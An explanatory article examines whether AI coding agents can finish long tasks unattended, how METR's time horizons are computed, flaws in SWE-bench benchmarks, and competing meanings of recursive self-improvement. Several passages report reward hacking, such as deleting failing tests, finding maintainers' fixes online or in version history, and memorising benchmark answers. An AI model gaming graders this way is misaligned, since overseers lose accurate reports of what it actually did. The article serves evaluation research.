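# Can AI coding agents finish long software tasks unattended, and does that show AI is improving itself?

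## What long unattended work means, and what self-improvement means

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools that let it read files, write code, run the code and react to the result. Programmers use these agents for everyday work, and the companies that build large AI models also use them in their research. Two claims about coding agents now appear regularly in company statements and in the press: that agents can do a week's work alone, and that AI is improving itself.

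Long unattended work is measured by how much an agent can do without help, while self-improvement concerns how new models are developed. An agent might finish week-long jobs on shopping websites without contributing to AI research, and researchers might work much faster with agents that never last an hour without help. People often confuse the two. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, starts its evidence on self-improving AI with the growing length of the software tasks that models can complete. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the pace of AI progress to a driver going from 60 miles per hour to 200. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) attributed that pace largely to models that help to build the next version of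 themselves.

### One bug fix, from instruction to result

A language model on its own only produces text. The software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold, or harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model and harness work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A small invented bug is enough to illustrate the steps.

A shop's program exports its orders to a spreadsheet, but the last order is always missing. A developer types one sentence asking the agent to fix this. The scaffold combines that sentence with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note on which folders the agent may change, and sends the result to the model as a prompt. The model outputs either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. Here, it outputs a request to search the project for the word "export". The scaffold runs the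 search, adds the results to the prompt and sends everything back. The model then outputs a request to open a file, which contains a counting loop that stops one line early.

The model then outputs an edit, followed by a request to run the project's tests. One test fails because another function had been compensating for the missing line and now adds an order twice. The scaffold adds the error message to the prompt, the model outputs a second edit, and the tests pass when the scaffold runs them again. The model then outputs a message with no tool request, which ends the loop and returns control to the developer.

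The loop ends when the agent stops requesting tools, whether or not it has fixed the bug, and its last message may be a question. A grader outside the loop therefore has to decide whether the agent succeeded. The grader can be a set of hidden tests, a human reviewer, or another model. Graders can be fooled. If the agent had deleted the failing test, the remaining tests would have passed, but the program would still have been wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a passing grade by exploiting the grader or the environment instead of doing the task.

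Unlike fixing this bug, a long job can exceed the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Every step makes the prompt longer, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it stops. Once the history passes a certain length, Codex's scaffold replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it, a process called compaction. Written notes also help, and for the long job in OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, the developer kept the specification, the plan, the working instructions and a status log in files that the agent could reread. How long an agent can work without help therefore depends on both the model and its scaffold, so a test result for one pairing may not hold for the same model in another scaffold.

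### Three clocks

"A week's work" could refer to any of three durations.

A task's human time is how long a skilled person takes to do it, whether measured or estimated. The running time is how long the agent spends on it. An intervention is any human message or action during the run that changes what the agent does, and the time between interventions is how long the agent works without one. A run is unattended if nobody corrects, prompts or rescues the agent between the instruction and the delivered result.

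The figure that people quote most often, the time horizon, is based on how long tasks take humans. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines METR's 50% time horizon as the human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR also publishes an 80% version, and it obtains both by fitting a curve to results on many tasks. METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains in answer to its first common question that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, in human time, and not how long agents can act autonomously.

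Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. One task of that length is moving a company's order records from one database system to another. Skilled contractors new to the project needed 16 hours for it, or two working days. An agent built on the model gets the same instructions and delivers a working result in two and a half hours (Run A). This speed is realistic, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. On another day, the same agent does the same job while a developer watches and corrects it twice (Run B). One evening, someone asks the agent to build a simple report page, which would take a person three hours, and goes home. The agent repeats failed attempts all night before it succeeds (Run C).

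| | Human time of the task | Running time | Longest stretch without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: database move, nobody watching | 16 hours | 2 hours 30 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Run B: database move, two corrections | 16 hours | 2 hours 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Run C: report page, overnight | 3 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |

Only Run C lasted 16 hours, and it was on the easiest task. Run B's task would take a person as long as Run A's, but Run B was not unattended at all. The horizon is a prediction that the model would succeed about half the time on tasks like the database move. It does not predict how long a run would last, and a person who wants to hand over such a job still has to plan for failure about half the time.

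The companies themselves confuse the time a task takes a person with the time an agent runs. Anthropic's essay correctly describes task length in one paragraph as the time that tasks take humans, but in another it turns a METR measurement of "at least" 16 hours into a time that the model "could work for". OpenAI's account of the long Codex job reports about 25 hours of uninterrupted running and presents METR's horizon as a framing for the same trend, although it doesn't estimate how long a person would have needed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post on how its researchers use agents, adds up the running time of all agents and divides it into eight-hour "agent-workdays". Eight hours of agents running may replace two weeks of somebody's work or none of it, so the agent-workday doesn't measure human labour, although its name suggests that it does. Readers misread the numbers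 too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a remark by MIT Technology Review that people often misinterpreted METR's original chart because its measures are complex.

How long a task takes in human time depends on who does it. METR's contractors are skilled but come to each task without background, so METR compares its figures to what a new hire or a freelancer could do. Someone who has maintained the same program for years might need far less time. A week-long task must also be a single piece of work. METR would not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could do them at the same time. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers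 the earlier ones.

### Three strengths of self-improvement

AI R&D is the research and engineering that people, and increasingly machines, do to design, train and test new AI systems. OpenAI divides this work into six categories, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Self-improvement means that AI systems help make better AI systems, with or without people involved. The strength of a self-improvement claim depends on how much of this work the AI does and who directs it.

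In the weakest sense, self-improvement means that people use AI to build AI faster, as when a researcher has an agent fix a bug in a training program. OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration*, defines recursive self-improvement, or RSI, about as broadly, as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. By that definition, an assistant that saves each researcher an hour a day would qualify if the researchers spent that time on the next model.

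A stronger claim is that AI carries out whole steps of AI R&D alone. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code without anyone suggesting a method, though people chose the goal and the measure of success beforehand. OpenAI's "research intern" also falls under this claim. The company uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because that definition includes how long tasks would take a person, readers can easily mistake a statement about task length for one about AI taking over research.

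The strongest claim is that AI designs and trains its own successor without people. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for this, as does The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. OpenAI calls it "full RSI". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark raised the prospect that each version of Claude could build the next without human involvement, as Axios reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

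So the same term covers both the weakest claim and the strongest. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer on the phrase's sudden popularity, quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. That is a modest claim under OpenAI's broad definition, but under Anthropic's it would mean that models had begun to take over building models. Readers need to know which definition a speaker is using before they can judge whether the claim is true.

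Self-improvement is "recursive" only if each generation of AI speeds up the making of the next. That can happen with people still in charge. Anthropic considers a future in which efficiency gains compound while humans keep setting the research directions and judging the results, and it treats this as separate from full recursive self-improvement.

### Level and rate

A level is what a model can do today. Two examples are a model's time horizon and its score on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. A rate is how fast models get better from one year to the next. One example is the doubling time, which is how long the best measured horizon takes to double.

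Suppose a company's best model scores 100 on some index, and its later models score 110, 120 and 130 at yearly intervals (invented numbers again). Each model sets a record, and the last may do work that the first could not, but the rate of progress stays at 10 points a year. If the next year's model scores 150, the rate has doubled. No one could have predicted that from the score of 130 alone.

Whether growth in time horizons counts as accelerating depends on the scale. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold each year, for example from 1 hour to 8 in the first year and to 64 in the second. The second year's gain in hours is eight times the first year's, but the horizon doubled three times in both years. Anyone who says progress is accelerating therefore needs to say which scale they mean.

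Self-improvement also requires that AI be a cause of the faster progress. A company's rate of progress might rise because it bought more chips, hired more people or found better data. To credit AI, one has to estimate how fast the company would have moved without it. A related measure, uplift, is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the output of a person or team. An uplift of three among programmers does not necessarily triple the rate of progress, because something other than programming may be delaying the next model.

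### What hangs on each claim

Anthropic has tied safety commitments to the rate of its AI progress. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, describes the company's policy as setting a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. The concern is that if each model arrives sooner, there is less time to check that it is safe before it helps build another. A longer time horizon does not by itself cross the threshold. OpenAI has stated its public research goals as levels of capability. After the research intern, it wants an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

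A company that watches only for the strongest form of self-improvement, the full automation of AI research, can miss an earlier speedup in that research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The objection seems logically right, because people with good AI assistants can work faster while still taking part in the research.

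Forecasters rely on both kinds of claim. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's task-length measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. It also describes people posting the chart online to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, so such extrapolations overstate what agents can do inside a company. That objection concerns how capable agents are, whereas thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, starts from an estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress and writes that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

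The two kinds of claim also need different evidence, and METR published on them separately in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested what public models can do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which required access to internal information. Anthropic agrees that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. The company had the right to redact METR's report and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check much less of that assessment than of a test on public models.

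## Measuring task length: how a time horizon is computed

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) introduced the time horizon and applied it to models going back to GPT-2. METR has since replaced some of the tasks and corrected the statistics, but the procedure is the same. Researchers collect tasks that a program can score, find out how long each one takes a skilled person, run every model on every task several times, fit a curve to the results, and read the 50% and 80% horizons off that curve.

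### The tasks

The 2025 study used 170 tasks from three suites. The largest, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), supplied 97 tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, all rated at eight hours. The remaining 66 tasks came from SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) and are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password. METR wrote SWAA because it needed tasks short enough to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3.

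In a nine-minute HCAST task, the agent has to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it has to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. In one of the eight-hour tasks, it has to write code for a graphics chip so that a program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster.

Every task comes with written instructions, any starting files, and a program that scores the result. METR uses a threshold to convert continuous scores to a pass or a fail. For HCAST, the threshold is the target score that human testers also aimed for. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked on the problem for seven to nine hours. Automatic scoring makes thousands of runs practical, but it limits the suite to work whose result a program can check.

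Many tasks are variations on one another, like crossword puzzles of different sizes. METR groups these into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of nine puzzles therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

### Timing people

For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR paid contractors to attempt the tasks in the same software environment as the agents. It recorded their screens and offered bonuses for finishing and for beating other contractors' times. METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks in a web app that could time answers to within about a second. Altogether, Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

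A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one contractor finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours, the square root of one times four, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. Using the geometric mean keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. In a note for METR (January 2026), one of the paper's main authors estimated that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer. Where nobody had completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimated its length. Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at Berkeley who reanalysed METR's data in October 2026, report that 29% of the human times in the current suite are expert estimates.

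Some features of this procedure make the human times too long. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. To measure the effect of the contractors' lack of background, METR gave them a handful of real issues from one of its own code repositories. They took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Agents succeeded on these issues about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. This fits METR's comparison of its figures to a new hire's work.

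Discarding failed attempts has the opposite effect, because it can shorten the recorded times. If five people try a task and only the two fastest finish, the recorded time comes from those two. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and the success rate on longer tasks was often below half. METR discards failures because many had causes that would not apply to a model: contractors got bored, lacked the right expertise, or could earn more by giving up early and moving on to easier tasks. Kwa and colleagues computed a time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the contractors themselves, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. They call this figure artificially low.

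The times are also noisy. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Even if these errors are random, they inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates.

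METR tried to undo the effect by adding more noise to the human times, observing how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top model in March 2026, the correction would lower the 50% horizon by 25% to 40%. METR warns against relying on that estimate. Adding roughly as much noise as the data already contain left the horizon unchanged in some simulations and more than doubled it in others.

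### Running the models and fitting the curve

METR first tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. In the main test, the model attempted each task about eight times in the 2025 study, while METR's current page describes six attempts. Each run has a limit on time and on how much text the model may produce. Reviewers then check suspicious successful runs for cheating. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

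The results are a long list of passes and failures, each with the human time of its task. METR fits this formula to them, separately for each model:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k is the slope, which sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the values of h and k that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so P is one half whatever the slope. Plotted against the logarithm of t, P follows an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve. The odds of failure against success are (t/h)^k, so each doubling of task length multiplies those odds by the same factor, 2^k.

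METR's March 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% success, and its figures imply a little over an hour at 80%. Rounding these to 12 hours and 1.5 hours makes the arithmetic easy. At 80% success the odds of failure are 1 to 4, so (t/h)^k must equal 1/4. With t at 1.5 hours and h at 12 hours, t/h is 1/8, and (1/8)^k equals 1/4 when k is 2/3.

With h and k known, the formula gives a task length for any success rate. At 90% success, the odds of failure are 1 to 9, so the task length is 1/27 of the horizon, or about 27 minutes. At 99%, the odds are 1 to 99, and the task length is about 1/985 of the horizon, or 44 seconds.

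| Success rate | METR's logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 44 seconds | 10 minutes |

The 90% and 99% figures are extrapolated from the curve, not measured. METR's January note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks had broken scoring programs, even a perfect model would pass only 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

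The 50% figure is an average across tasks of similar length, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models in the data, Fithian and Nguyen found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% expected from the fitted curve if runs were independent. Rerunning a model on a task it has failed is therefore less likely to help than a 50% success rate suggests.

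### A constant chance of failure

The right-hand column of the table uses a simpler curve, which Ord (2025) proposed for the same data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* The curve assumes that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. The 50% horizon, h, is then a half-life, and the success rate on a task of length t is one half to the power t/h. An agent that completes one-day tasks half the time would complete two-day tasks a quarter of the time. Ord explains this by treating a long task as a chain of steps, where failing any one step fails the whole task. This model has no slope to fit, so the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

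For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data that Ord used, METR measured time horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord considered the ratio between them, 0.25, close enough to what a constant failure rate predicts, given the noise. In the worked example the ratio is 0.125. Compared with a constant failure rate, an agent on METR's curve fails more often on short tasks and less often on very long ones. For a 24-hour task in the example, METR's formula gives a 39% chance of success and Ord's gives 25%.

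One explanation, which Ord raised in a footnote, is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on the half of tasks that suit it well and 3 hours 20 minutes on the other half, and that it fails at a constant rate on each kind. Its 50% horizon across all the tasks is about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon is only about 2 hours 20 minutes, because it starts failing the unsuitable tasks at short lengths. GPT-5's unanimous passes and failures are consistent with this explanation.

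The curve fitting probably widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, yet models occasionally fail them. A few such failures are so improbable under a steep curve that the fitting produces a shallower one, which reaches 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one. METR checked this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

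The mismatch is therefore weak evidence against Ord's account of how an agent fails on any one task, but better evidence that dividing the 50% horizon by three doesn't give a reliable 80% horizon. METR also tried a survival curve in which the failure rate can rise or fall with task length, and it predicted held-out results about as well as the logistic curve. The choice of curve matters more at 80% than at 50%. Reasonable alternatives changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Jonas Moss argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the published 80% horizons were off by a factor of ten, and a statistician who works with METR agreed with how he calculated them.

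### What METR changed in 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST. It removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring programs had errors, or agents could cheat too easily. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have times measured by having people do the task, one fewer than before, and the rest have estimated times.

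METR also moved its tests to Inspect, a framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute. The move had little effect on the results, although GPT-4o and o3 did slightly better under the old setup. The new tasks had a larger effect. METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, so this drop of about a fifth came from the change in tasks. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

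On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program. The program had penalized large values of k, a common statistical technique called regularization, and this made every curve slightly too shallow. The error raised the 50% horizon for the strongest models and tended to lower the 80% horizon for all models. Reducing the penalty to almost zero cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Earlier 50% figures for top models, including those in the January release, are therefore somewhat too high.

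Fithian and Nguyen found a different problem with the curve. Instead of assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, they estimated the relationship from the data. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than shorter ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases look the same on METR's chart. For the strongest models, which are well past that range, Fithian and Nguyen's estimates nearly match METR's. But they see no reason why the relationship should stay regular for tasks longer than those in the current suite.

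### Few long tasks, wide intervals

METR uses bootstrapping to show how much a horizon depends on the particular tasks in the suite. A program randomly samples task families, then tasks within them, then runs of those tasks, allowing repeats each time, and fits the curve again. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval.

The suite has plenty of tasks on either side of a one-hour horizon. A model with a 12-hour horizon passes most of METR's tasks, so the position of its curve depends on a few dozen long ones, none over 30 hours. Leaving out some of the hard tasks raises the 50% point a lot, while the short tasks limit how far it can fall, so the interval extends mainly upwards. On the old suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The long tasks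 added in January reduced the upper limit from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

A few tasks can change a model's time horizon a lot. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from four RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.5 had succeeded on these in at most half of its runs, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in nearly all. METR attributes the improvement to Opus 4.6 being especially good at optimisation problems like these. Training on the public tasks would also explain it, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers.

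The shortage dates back to at least December 2025, when a blog post, *How to game the METR plot*, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that decided most of that year's readings. The post argued that a company could raise its score by training on similar material, sometimes unintentionally, because the task topics were public. One of the paper's authors, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, explained that METR had made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated, and METR now labels readings above 16 hours unreliable.

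Comparisons between models are more certain than the intervals suggest, because all models take the same tasks. If the suite contains unusually easy long tasks, every strong model's horizon rises. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any single model's horizon. Their 95% interval for the doubling time was 166 to 240 days.

### Unrealistic tasks and unrepresentative testers

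In a Transformer essay against the METR graph, Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human testers were few and unrepresentative. METR's own paper supports much of the first point. The tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely penalize a single mistake, and take place in environments that change only when the agent changes them. METR has also found that agents do considerably worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. The horizon can be very different for other kinds of work. For operating a computer by looking at the screen, METR measured horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

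The best reply is that unrealistic tasks distort the length of the time horizon more than its growth trend. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources and changing surroundings. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. A reader replying to Witkin on Transformer also argued that the graph clearly carries some information and that critics should predict where it will fail to generalise.

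This is only a partial reply, because even the messier half of METR's suite consists of tasks that a program can score. Companies train their models heavily on this kind of work. Progress could be slower on work that no program can check, and the paper doesn't rule this out.

Most of the testers had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they averaged about five years' experience. They were unfamiliar with the work they were given, and their pay scheme encouraged giving up. A different group might well have produced different times. But if everyone in that group took twice as long on every task, every model's horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same.

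An error that grows with task length matters more. Suppose METR's long tasks take half as long as recorded, while the short ones are right. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from about 4 minutes to 12 hours, or seven and a half doublings. Correcting the error would remove one of them, and the long-run trend would remain. But the horizon doubled only about twice between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, and the same error could account for one of those doublings. METR's January note includes a similar warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that because most of the longer tasks have no measured times, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

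### Is 50% too low a bar?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critique of the original 2025 chart, Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He is right that it is a low bar for deciding what to hand over to an agent. METR concedes in its January note that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

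METR chose a 50% success rate because it can estimate that point with the least data, and because the threshold hardly affects the measured rate of progress. In the 2025 study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days compared with 207. If that pattern also holds at higher success rates, a stricter standard delays when agents reach a given task length without changing how quickly their horizons double.

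The delay could still be long. With the slope from the worked example, the 80% horizon is three doublings behind the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about ten behind. At one doubling every 131 days, ten doublings take about three and a half years. On Ord's curve, the 99% horizon is only about six doublings behind, which is a little over two years at the same pace.

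## Deciding whether an agent really finished the task without help

An unattended completion rate is the share of runs in which an agent delivers a finished result without help. Whoever publishes such a rate has to decide who judges the result, what counts as help, and which runs to include. In an invented example, a company gives an agent 100 programming jobs and runs it once on each. The final code passes the tests in 60 runs, but the agent cheated in 8 of them. Programmers who know the project would accept 26 of the other 52 results into the product, but the agent needed a message from a person to produce 10 of those 26.

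| What counts as completion | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The code passes the tests | 60 | 60% |
| It passes, and the agent did not cheat | 52 | 52% |
| The result is also fit to use | 26 | 26% |
| Nobody helped either | 16 | 16% |

The company could publish any of these as its agent's completion rate without stating a false number. It could also publish an intervention rate of 38%, because 10 of the 26 usable results involved help. The rate over all 100 runs might be quite different, since people also send messages to agents that later fail.

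### Hidden tests and human reviewers

SWE-bench Verified, for years the usual benchmark for coding agents, grades them with tests they can't see. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source projects. The agent gets the report and the project's code from before the problem was fixed, and it has to change the code to fix the problem. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the grader then runs two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The other group passes both before and after a correct fix, so it catches changes that break something else. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

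Grading with tests takes few resources and applies the same standard to every model. But tests cover only what their writers thought to check, and they can't easily measure whether the next programmer will understand the code or whether the documentation is good.

In August 2025, METR gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that is now several generations old. The projects' maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the issues, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the results by hand and judged that none was ready to be added to the official code.

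Only four of those 15 results passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests for the new code, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not properly do what the issue asked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each one, about a third of the time the original work took.

Four results are too few to establish a rate, and the reviewers were not the maintainers. METR (2026) addressed both weaknesses in a larger study in March. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68% of them.

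METR divided each model's merge rate by that 68% baseline, so if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the model scores 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between test scores and merge rates from 35 percentage points to about 24. Even then, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjustment assumes that chance and personal taste affected human and AI patches equally. Some maintainers may have recognised the old human patches, which would make the baseline too high and the models look worse than they were.

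METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the fault it had found in all four test-passing results in August 2025. This made the review more lenient than a real one. It was harsher in another way, because the agents had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches. But a single attempt is the right condition for measuring how often agents finish tasks unattended, since a reviewer's comment counts as help.

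Maintainers may reject a smaller share of the work of late-2026 agents. METR did find signs that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, by about 10 points a year, but it considers this weak evidence. The difference shrank to 4 points, well within the margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail an agent that has done the job. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such cases. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that many faulty problems remained. At least six engineers had examined each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of those problems.

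In 35.5% of the audited problems, solutions could pass the tests only if they were written in one particular way. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. The tests require a function named `get_annotation`, but the issue doesn't mention that name, so a working solution that uses any other name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the task didn't mention. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a patch that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two.

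About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. An agent that solved all the others but could not guess the hidden requirements would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so lack of skill could explain very little of the gap to 100%.

Some models had been trained on the answers, because the projects are public and companies train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, it recalled a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description did not, along with the software version that introduced it. Every model that OpenAI checked could reproduce original fixes or exact task details for at least some problems.

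OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew that advice in July, after an audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents confirmed that 200 of these were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, as before, but others were so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered loose tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more than twice as many as the agent-assisted review did.

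The best pass rate on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 72.6% sound, so the best model must have passed dozens of broken ones. Loose tests, memorised answers or good guesses could explain those passes, and the score does not show which.

In METR's March study, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This result and the first of these audits can both be right. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged patches that models had written, and a model can write a bad patch for a task whose tests are also bad. METR's sample was small, however, covering 27 issues from three projects.

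### Reward hacking

A coding agent can use its tools to find the answer or get around the grader. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, report that they and other testers have seen this in practice. NIST, the centre's parent agency, lists examples, including agents that found SWE-bench fixes by searching a project's version history. When the testing company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosted many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%. METR saw the same behaviour in August 2025 and excluded several runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had found the maintainers' own solution online.

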